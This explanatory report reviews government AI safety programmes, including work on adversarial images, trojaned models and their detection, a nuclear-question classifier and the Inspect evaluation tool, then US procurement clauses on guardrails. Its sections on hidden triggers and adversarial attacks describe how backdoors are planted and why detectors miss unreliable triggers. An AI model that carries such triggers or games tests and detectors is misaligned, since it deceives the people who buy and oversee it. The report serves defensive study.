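DARPA, the Pentagon agency that had paid for secure operating systems in the 1970s under the name ARPA, ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. The best image recognition systems were by then neural networks, which reach decisions through millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. DARPA wanted analysts and drone operators to see why a system had made a recommendation so that they could judge when to ignore it. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective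 by the programme's managers and its evaluator.

Several teams produced saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that mattered most to the system's decision. One way to make such a map is to cover a small patch of the picture, record how far the system's confidence falls, and repeat this for every patch.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Matt Turek, who managed the programme from 2019, summarises user studies with about 12,700 participants. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. In one study, radiologists saw examples chosen to show how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung, and could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they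 could predict the patient's actual condition.

One of the eleven teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), reported more bluntly in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that many AI agents trained by trial and error looked capable but were too brittle for anyone to explain. Users also formed very wrong ideas of how an AI worked, and often kept them.

The programme left an open-source toolkit, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Kitware, a software company, added it to JATIC, a collection of AI testing tools funded by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) announced a further one-year award of $2.2 million to maintain the toolkit and a companion tool. An office in the sponsor's own department was therefore paying for the toolkit, whereas collision avoidance for the F-16 had no such funder for years after its demonstration.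 But Kitware described wider use in operational settings as a future goal. The tools also concentrated on computer vision, so a tester could use them to investigate why a model misread a photograph, but not why a chatbot gave bad advice.

### Images that deceive a machine

A carefully designed sticker can make image recognition software mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) looked for defences against such attacks. It ran for about four years and was due to end in fiscal year 2024. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of its teams.

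Software can be vulnerable to changes that a person would barely notice because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n numbers in an image by a weight of typical size w and adds up the results to get a score for "tank". An attacker who shifts every number by a small amount ε, always in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by

n × ε × w

Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and moves the score by only about √n × ε × w. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the attack moves the score almost 400 times as far as the noise does. Real neural networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this over small changes.

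GARD's researchers built Armory, a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks under repeatable conditions. The programme also paid for improvements to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that began outside GARD, as DARPA (2021) acknowledged. Turek said in March 2024 that DARPA had given some of the tools to the CDAO and that GARD's defences were state of the art, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon's own budget documents described existing defences as brittle, so state of the art was a modest standard. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025. The total costs of GARD and the other American programmes are harder to establish.

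IBM, which created the toolbox, then adapted part of it for JATIC, with an emphasis on defence needs such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. The toolbox has also kept a wider following. In March 2026 it contained more than 55 attacks and more than 30 defences, and had 5,900 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users give stars to projects that interest them, according to Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*. A later version of Armory had 18 stars in about December 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. Stars are a poor measure of use, but the difference is large. GARD can be given only limited credit for the more popular tool, because it existed before DARPA funded it.

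The explanation toolkit and the robustness toolbox both reached an office that tests AI, but neither had an obvious route from there into a drone or a targeting system, because someone would first have to write a requirement that the software withstand deceptive images. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) described the programme in *GARD* (2022), which shows that the office was interested but does not oblige any weapons programme to use the results.

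### Models with hidden triggers

An organisation that downloads an AI model usually cannot inspect how it was trained. A malicious trainer can plant a trojan, hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger, such as a phrase or image, appears. For example, a trojan in a network monitoring system could let an attacker through whenever their traffic contained the trigger.

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find trojans in finished models. It extended the programme in 2022 to cover removing them, and had ended it by early 2025. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester can compare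 the model with similar ones known to be clean or poisoned. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that would cause it. The software starts with a guess at the input, measures how changes to it affect the model's output, and adjusts it repeatedly. If a short phrase or small patch forces the same wrong output almost every time, the model probably has a trojan. Trigger inversion takes far more computing power than weight analysis, but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

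The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the teams' detectors on hidden sets of models. The main score was the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams each scored 1 on models whose triggers all worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst score was about the same as guessing. This was a serious weakness, because an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly does not need it to work every time. But 12 models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 when triggers were unreliable.

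The programme also showed that a trojan leaves a strong trace while it is active. Evaluators averaged a model's internal states on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and how far the model's state on a new input lies along it indicates whether the trojan is active. Across the trojans in 40 models, the median score was 0.993, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. But the evaluators needed the trigger to calculate the direction, and a buyer with a suspect model does not know it.

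IARPA designed TrojAI when a typical target was an image classifier. Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas it did not cover, though the leading models of the time were already much larger. They say traditional detection methods are obsolete and need too much computation to run on today's large language models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments, a trigger only five fragments long could be any of about 3 × 10²² sequences, and a trigger can also be an idea or the course of a conversation. Even clean models pick up accidental triggers, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, and these caused false alarms. When a detector did find a trojan, nobody could guarantee its complete removal.

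In its account of commercial and governmental impact, the final report names no deployed system that uses TrojAI's detectors. Agencies might use them in secret, but the technical results would give a buyer good reason to hesitate. Reese and colleagues recommended testing models before critical use and combining several defences. They thought TrojAI was ending too soon, and expected other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue the work.

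### Britain's plan for mathematical guarantees

Testing can show that an AI system behaved well in the cases somebody tried. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wanted proof that covered the other cases too. It launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gave its budget as £59 million. The original plan was to let powerful AI act in places such as a power grid only through a "gatekeeper". In outline, it would work like this:

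1. Engineers, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They specify an acceptable risk, such as a maximum probability of a blackout.
3. An AI proposes a control system, together with a certificate showing that the system meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and the gatekeeper lets the control system run only if the check succeeds.

One kind of certificate is a function B that assigns every state x of the grid a number of zero or more. B must be at least 1 in every blackout state, and its expected value must never rise as the system runs. The probability of ever reaching a blackout from x is then at most B(x), so a value of 0.001 guarantees a risk of no more than one in a thousand. Finding such a function can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed one is usually much easier, so the search is a good task for an AI that nobody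 fully trusts. The guarantee applies only to the mathematical model, so if the engineers forgot about ice on the power lines, B(x) leaves out that risk.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for this work, shortly before applications were due to close. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ARIA would probably not have selected any team. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and AI companies seemed likely to develop the necessary abilities without ARIA's funding. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the competition to the programme's software tools. It is sensible to stop a project whose product will soon exist anyway, and ARIA did so before choosing a team to fund.

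*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. This change matters more for adoption because such an agreement could have worked like a mandate. Without one, a developer who accepted a gatekeeper would have to wait for proofs while its rivals released their products.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, has made cybersecurity its initial focus, where DARPA's HACMS programme had already shown that formally verified software was possible. ARIA says it is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can produce proofs for production software and hardware, including code on Android devices and systems that contain AI agents. Software suppliers have their own reasons to want fewer security flaws, so these projects do not depend on an international agreement, but they do need proofs to become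 cheaper. Honeywell's decision to drop proofs from its secure operating system would be harder to justify today if AI could write them for a small fraction of the price.

ARIA plans to release its toolkit as open source. Dalrymple expects AI companies to want it as a source of training exercises, since a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of test cases. That would give them a commercial reason to use a safety tool. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to expect much use in deployed systems.

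### A classifier for questions about nuclear weapons

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted to detect people seeking help with nuclear weapons without blocking engineering students. Its staff could not see the classified information that makes some questions dangerous. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile, had this information, but Anthropic would not show it users' private conversations. Anthropic has described how the two organizations worked around this.

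NNSA staff spent a year from April 2024 probing Claude in a secure environment. NNSA then wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy low enough to share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels mail. To test it, Anthropic generated artificial questions from NNSA's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the labels to check. They repeated this until both were satisfied. Anthropic did not publish the project's cost or how the two sides divided it.

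The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful questions, flagged none of the benign ones and was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall. Since every mistake was a missed harmful question, the share of harmful questions in the test must have been about

(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) = 0.73

The test used more than 300 questions, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, so only about 80 were benign. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 benign questions could still wrongly flag almost 4 per cent of them in wider use. Even a rate of 1 per cent would matter, because harmful conversations are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, the classifier would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

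When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Software that reviews several flagged conversations together then correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025 and called it an experimental addition to its safeguards, but gave no error rates for real users.

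Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise security theatre, arguing that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This objection is strong for secret designs, but weaker if a capable model can help someone combine and apply public information. NNSA has not published what its staff got Claude to reveal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the classifier prevents.

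Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. There is no public evidence that any of them adopted it. They may have built something similar without announcing it, since describing a detector can help people evade it. A later Anthropic page refers to the work with NNSA in the past tense, which suggests the partnership has ended, but not that Anthropic stopped using the classifier.

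### Inspect, a tool that others did adopt

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, wrote a program called Inspect to run its tests. It released Inspect as open source in May 2024 and uses it for many of its evaluations of leading models, according to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to a model and a method of scoring the answers. The procedure can include a long conversation or let the model use tools such as a web browser, and a second model can score the answers. Because the tasks are separate from the model, a tester does not have to rewrite an evaluation to run it on a new model. Programmers outside the institute can add the parts they need as separate packages instead of waiting for the institute to add them.

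Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, already had its own software and had used it for tens of thousands of test samples. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that it switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid solving problems that other testers had already solved. This is better evidence of adoption than a download count, because Apollo gave up a working alternative. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a shared collection of dozens of ready-made evaluations, which the institute built with two outside organisations, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. By about September 2025, Inspect had 1,281 stars on GitHub and 286 "forks", copies that people make in order to change the code, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect*. The later version of Armory had five forks about three months after that.

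Inspect is easier to adopt than most safeguards because it does not change the product. Its tests can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but a developer can run every test and still release the model without acting on the results.

### Why some results found users

| Result | Fit with current models | Cost of integration | Openness | Who wanted the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI toolkit | Image recognition only | Low for testing | Open code | The Pentagon's AI office |
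| GARD tools | Mainly image recognition | Low for testing; higher for adding defences to a product | Open code and data | The Pentagon's AI office |
| TrojAI detectors | Poor for the largest language models | High; each new kind of model needs fresh tuning | Public test data and leaderboard | No customer named |
| Safeguarded AI tools | Designed to work with current AI | High; someone must write a model and a specification | Open code planned | Funded projects, but no outside buyer yet |
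| Nuclear classifier | Good when launched | Low for Anthropic; others need NNSA's help or its list | Method described, but no public code or data | Anthropic |
| Inspect | Good | Low | Open code | The institute itself, then Apollo and others |

Openness does not explain the pattern. TrojAI published its test data and a leaderboard, but Reese and colleagues wrote that they had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers. Anthropic kept its classifier private and used it. Openness probably matters more for whether a result spreads beyond its first user, since Apollo could try Inspect for three months without asking permission.

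The Security Institute and Anthropic both built tools for jobs they already had to do, so they would have noticed quickly if the tools did not work, and they did not have to persuade another office to pay for integration. DARPA and IARPA do not operate the systems they hoped to protect. But Inspect and the classifier are also newer than the three American programmes, so the models they were built for have had less time to change. Six examples are too few to tell how much it helped to have a user and how much it helped to be recent.

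### Results other than products

A research agency can reasonably object to this measure. Turek said at a public event in March 2024 that DARPA works very early in the research process, looking for capabilities that could transform a field, DefenseScoop reported. Many of its projects should fail, because if few did, a sponsor with a better claim on the money could have funded them instead. Researchers also take what they learn to other employers, and ideas from one programme can reappear in another that is more likely to produce something useful.

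One of the Explainable AI teams built a tool that helped people look for trojans, and in 2020 a person using it did better than the automatic detectors of the time. The team also found that someone who did not know a poisoned model's planted trigger could exploit the model with a different one. HACMS gave ARIA a working example, and ARIA chose Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, as its chief executive. David Gunning, who created the Explainable AI programme, had earlier managed the DARPA research behind Apple's Siri and a command system that the US Army adopted.

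Programme managers benefit from this defence, and it is hard to test. Academic interest in explanations and deceptive images was already growing when DARPA began to fund them, so some of the same papers and careers would have followed anyway. The American agencies also promised more than ideas. According to GARD's budget documents, the programme would produce AI systems suitable for use against an adversary, and IARPA wanted to protect systems that intelligence agencies rely on.

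Even a good idea becomes harder to use if nobody maintains the software. Kitware's award of $2.2 million for a year's work on two toolkits was less than a quarter of what the Pentagon requested for GARD's final year. Similar awards would keep more research usable until an office needs it.

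## What rules for buying AI ask of suppliers

The General Services Administration, which bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with air bags for federal agencies in the 1980s, now negotiates AI contracts for the whole US government. Since 19 October 2026, its new contracts for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have had to include a clause on safety guardrails. These are the training and filters that keep a model from giving harmful answers. Suppliers must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens the guardrails, but the clause does not set a minimum for how strong the guardrails must be.

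Most terms in public AI contracts protect the buyer's data, for example by forbidding the supplier to train its next model on an agency's documents. Others protect the buyer's results, for example by letting the agency test a replacement model before the supplier withdraws the old one. Far fewer protect third parties, such as a claimant whom an AI system wrongly flags as a fraud, or someone whom a user harms with a chatbot's help. We would expect this from the truck office's arithmetic, because an agency bears the loss from a leak or a bad answer itself, while most of a third party's loss falls outside its budget.

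### The White House memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls them "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that officials can follow. The memoranda bind agencies, so they affect suppliers only through the contracts that agencies write.

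The Biden administration issued the first memo, M-24-10, in March 2024. It set minimum practices for two categories of AI: systems that could affect people's rights and systems that could affect their safety. A second memo later that year covered purchasing. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced both, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The new memo on use, M-25-21, merged the two categories into one called high-impact AI. According to Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines*, that category covers systems whose outputs materially affect rights, services, safety or sensitive federal resources.

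An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train staff to oversee it, and offer a remedy or appeal to people affected by its decisions, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. OMB's memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, states that the agency "must have a plan to discontinue its use" if the system performs badly. These duties are the strongest protections for third parties in the federal rules, and they fall on the agency. The supplier mainly has to give the agency the information it needs to carry them out.

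Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* describes two ways around the requirements. A pilot can be exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and people can opt in or out where possible. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or interfere with critical operations. Agencies must publish their waivers with a justification, so outsiders can see how often agencies use them.

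M-25-22, the companion memo on purchasing, mostly protects the buyer's interests. It told agencies to keep control of their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and favour American AI. M-26-04 was issued in December 2025 to carry out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and to write that requirement into their contracts. Both principles concern the quality of the answers officials receive. None of these memos states how reliably a model must refuse to help with, say, a chemical weapon.

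### Whether agencies comply

The agency that wants to use a system also decides whether it is high-impact, carries out the assessment and grants any waiver. The main public evidence is the inventory of AI uses that each agency must publish every year.

GAO found in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI inventories had left out information or got it wrong. Agencies have had more uses to list since then. In a 2025 review of 11 agencies, GAO counted 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and the number involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Agencies classed about 350 of the roughly 2,100 uses in the 2024 government-wide inventory as affecting rights or safety, so the minimum practices applied to about one use in six.

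That could be the right proportion, since much government AI sorts mail or drafts summaries. But an agency that puts a system in the lower category avoids the work, and an inventory entry shows only that someone reported doing an assessment. To judge the assessment's quality, an auditor would have to read it and try the system, much as GAO read the Army's accident investigations instead of relying on the Army's totals.

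### Three versions of one clause

GSA's first draft of an AI clause, published on 6 March 2026, would have applied to almost any AI that a contractor supplied or used under a GSA contract. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the model. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects this to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow "all lawful purposes".

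GSA wrote that the bar on refusals did not "require retraining of the model or alteration of model weights". Developers could therefore keep refusals they had trained into the model but would have to remove any that came from a separate filter or a usage policy. Anthropic's nuclear classifier is a separate filter, so if Anthropic had used it to block answers to officials, the company would have had to argue that doing so was more than a discretionary policy.

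Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that the draft clause left "discretionary policies" undefined and that developers cannot cleanly separate or disable safety mechanisms built in during training. In the same draft, GSA claimed a right to have suppliers set aside some of their guardrails, but also required them to give notice within seven days of a change that "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints".

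In June GSA published a new draft in the Federal Register, with comments due by 3 August. The draft dropped both provisions. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the government's licence now covered only the purposes set out in each contract, and only features that the supplier sold commercially. An agency would get the same guardrails as other customers unless it and the supplier agreed otherwise.

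GSA released the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to include it in new contracts from 19 October. They can choose whether to add it to existing contracts (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA also planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of standing contracts, in November.

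| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Almost any AI supplied or used under a GSA contract | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature, including office software; not the contractor's internal tools |
| Neutrality and accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to meet the unbiased AI principles | A duty to "ensure" that the system meets them | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
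| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must maximise their use of American models | Exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Other firms in the supply chain | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four roles | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
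| Supplier's share of shutdown costs if the government ends the contract for cause | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set by the contracting officer | Up to 25 per cent of the order |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Seven days | Seven days, or as soon as practicable in an emergency | Seven days |

### What the final clause requires

The duties in the final clause differ in strength as well as in whom they protect. The table draws on Will's report, a second Wiley alert (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*), and Zava's (2026) commentary for private buyers, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

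| Duty of the supplier | Mainly protects | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Delete government data and any model trained on it when the contract ends, and document the deletion | Buyer's data | Firm |
| Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | Buyer's data | Firm |
| Give access to a replacement model before withdrawing the old one, for 30 days (major version) or 15 (minor) | Buyer's results | Reasonable efforts |
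| Configure the model to answer factual questions accurately | Buyer's results | Reasonable efforts |
| Provide a record of an AI agent's actions and sources | Buyer's results, and people who want to contest a decision | Only if the system performs and records those steps |
| Provide tools for the government's own tests | Buyer's results, and third parties if the agency tests for harm to them | Best efforts |
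| Report weaker guardrails within seven days | Buyer's results, and third parties if the agency acts on the notice | Firm, once the supplier has identified the change |

None of these duties mainly protects third parties. Three could help third parties, but only if an official uses the record, the test or the notice for that purpose.

The record of an agent's actions explains less than the tools DARPA wanted from its Explainable AI programme. Zava notes that GSA concedes in its text that the record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It is closer to an audit log, which can show that an agent consulted the wrong database but not why it accepted what it found there.

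The notice about guardrails can come late. Suppose a supplier updates a model on 1 March, and its tests show on 20 March that the new version gives more dangerous answers. The supplier has until 27 March to tell the government, and by then officials will have used the new version for almost four weeks. A supplier that never runs the tests owes no notice, because it has not identified anything. But the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any harmful effects found, so a supplier that reports honestly will give the agency useful information.

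The right to test could make up for this, because it does not depend on what the supplier chooses to measure. The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of bias, truthfulness, safety and other matters, using its own benchmarks on the system as its staff use it. Testing the system as staff use it matters because a model can behave well on a developer's test site and badly once a contractor has connected it to an agency's files and given it different instructions.

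A useful test also has to be large enough. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share p₁ of dangerous test questions before an update and p₂ after it. For a four-in-five chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an agency needs about this many questions for each version:

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

If the rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent, n is about 760. With 100 questions per version, the agency would expect one failure before the update and three after it, a difference that could easily be chance. A few thousand automated questions are cheap to run, and a free tool such as Inspect can run them within the 30 days the government gets to try a major new version. Writing good questions is harder, and an agency without anyone to do it will get little from the right to test.

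Even with a perfect test, the final clause would not define what counts as a pass. It does not require any specific safeguard, such as a filter for questions about weapons, a maximum rate of harmful answers, or a certificate from an outside examiner. Unlike the Orange Book, whose detailed classes agencies were free to ignore, the clause is mandatory for GSA's contracting officers but defines no classes. An agency could add its own threshold to an order and enforce it through its right to suspend a model at any time.

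### Objections and what GSA changed

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and many objected that the clause departed from the usual commercial terms for software. GSA had tried to match those terms for about a decade, according to JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the clause to exempt companies that run language models unless they build custom systems for the government, because the exempted companies would probably be unable to comply.

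Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* illustrates the problem with a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its AI from a large developer. Under the March draft, the company would have had to answer for the developer's compliance with every provision, even though it could not negotiate the developer's standard online agreement. The final clause requires contractors to use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors, and passes duties down only to those that handle government data. If the developer withdraws a model, the company must give notice within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement once it is available.

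This makes the clause workable, but it may give the weakest duties to the company with the most control over the guardrails. A small contractor can hardly report a change in a model's behaviour that the developer has not told it about.

Cost was another complaint. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, asked for a phased timetable and fewer compliance burdens (PSC, 2026). Its members would pay for compliance, so it has an interest in lowering the cost, but a fixed cost does take a larger share of a small supplier's revenue. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a firm with $5 million in federal sales and 0.1% for one with $500 million. GSA narrowed the scope of the clause and capped the shutdown costs, which should help smaller firms the most.

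Open models raised a different difficulty. A contractor can download one whose developer has no contract with anyone in the chain and may never learn that a federal agency is using it. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes its own models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely accepted that principle for subcontractors. It made exceptions to its foreign-control requirements only for open-source components and for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Most well-known open models come with weights alone, so they do not qualify. A buyer who has only the weights cannot see what the model was trained on, and TrojAI showed how hard it is to find a hidden trigger afterwards. GSA therefore had a reason for the distinction, though a trigger can also be hidden among billions of documents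 in published training data.

BSA also asked the government to use widely available tests in place of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". Suppliers suffered from unpredictable evaluators in the 1980s, and a company that doesn't know the test cannot design for it. But a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them without making it safer, which is why the evaluators in TrojAI kept their test models hidden. GSA could address both concerns by publishing what it tests and what counts as a pass, while keeping the questions secret. The final clause still lets the government use its own benchmarks.

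Contractors and civil liberties groups both criticized the neutrality requirement. GSA removed most mentions of the unbiased AI principles. "Hallelujah," said Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Contractors must still hand over documents on the principles if asked, and the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. An official who dislikes a model's answers could use that phrase against the supplier, which is a more immediate threat to the supplier than anything in the clause about dangerous answers.

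GSA does not plan to publish a line-by-line account of its changes, so outsiders can't tell which comments persuaded it. The duty to report weaker guardrails stayed in all three versions, although BSA had asked for changes to the notification rules. It probably remained because it costs suppliers little. Requiring stronger guardrails would have cost them more and met more resistance.

### European clauses and a Californian form

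The European Union's model contract clauses for AI go much further. Procurement specialists supported by the European Commission based them on terms that the city of Amsterdam had developed for algorithms, and updated them in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems, such as one that helps decide who receives benefits, and a lighter version is for other systems.

Under the full version, the supplier must run a risk management system that covers dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the contract takes third parties into account. The supplier must also control the quality of its training data, keep technical documents and logs, and make human oversight possible. The buyer and supplier write the required levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity into an annex. The buyer can then test the system against those numbers before accepting it, whereas GSA's clause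 sets none.

But public bodies in Europe don't have to use the clauses. The clauses also leave out price, liability and intellectual property, so a buyer has to include them in a larger contract. They closely follow the EU AI law's requirements for high-risk systems, which will bind suppliers whoever the customer is. The clauses are therefore most useful before those requirements apply, and for buyers who want to specify what compliance means for their own system.

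After an order by the governor in 2023, California required companies bidding for state contracts to disclose any generative AI in what they were selling and describe it in a fact sheet. State technology staff assess the risk before the purchase goes ahead. Disclosure gives the state information it would otherwise lack, but it depends on both the supplier and the state recognising risks.

A related Californian law shows how badly self-reporting can fail. It required a yearly inventory of high-risk automated systems in state government. In 2025 the news site CalMatters reported that almost 200 state bodies had responded and none had declared such a system, although California's prisons use software that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Some bodies may have read the legal definition narrowly, and others may have wanted to avoid attention. The inventory is separate from the form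 for suppliers, but both rely on self-reporting, as the federal inventories do.

### Can public purchases change the common product?

On revenue alone, the federal government looks too small a customer to change what AI companies sell to everyone. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. In February 2026 the company put its annual revenue at $14 billion, based on recent sales. Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole amount, averaging $100 million a year, that would have been less than 1 per cent of that revenue. Other agencies buy AI too, and sales through resellers make the total hard to measure, but their purchases would have to be many times larger to dominate the company's plans.

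GSA has so far used the government's size mainly to lower prices. In August 2025 it arranged for agencies to use Claude or ChatGPT for a year for $1. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GSA agreed a 40 per cent discount on Anthropic's usage charges with no minimum purchase. That is a good deal for taxpayers, but a supplier that cannot count on any particular volume has little reason to redesign its product for the customer. Federal approval may be worth more to a supplier than the sales, because banks and hospitals could take it as a sign of quality. That would give GSA more influence than its spending alone does.

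Whether a safeguard requested by one agency reaches other customers depends as much on the kind of safeguard as on the size of the order. A developer can switch a filter on for one customer at almost no cost, and the large AI companies already offer government editions, so an agency that asked for a new filter would probably get one, but other customers would not. Keeping a second model is expensive, so a safeguard that requires different training is more likely to reach everyone, but the supplier is also more likely to refuse the request, a conflict that GSA's clause avoids.

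The easiest way for GSA to influence other customers would be to publish its test results, as NHTSA does with its crash ratings. GSA's first draft instead classed the benchmarks and test data as government data. It allowed officials to share results with the supplier to help it fix problems, but did not provide for sharing them with anyone else. Publishing a score for each model would not reveal the test questions, and it would let a hospital or a school choose a safer model without having to negotiate.

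## When the buyer wants fewer restrictions: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In June 2026 GSA withdrew its proposal to stop AI suppliers from refusing lawful government work under their own policies. The Pentagon had made a similar demand months earlier and did not withdraw it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use of Claude, but it would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label usually goes to firms suspected of ties to hostile governments. In most of the earlier cases a buyer failed to ask for a safeguard, whereas here the buyer asked a supplier to remove restrictions and cut it off when it refused.

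### From contract to designation

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes many of the emails, memos and letters in the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they had always banned the two disputed uses.

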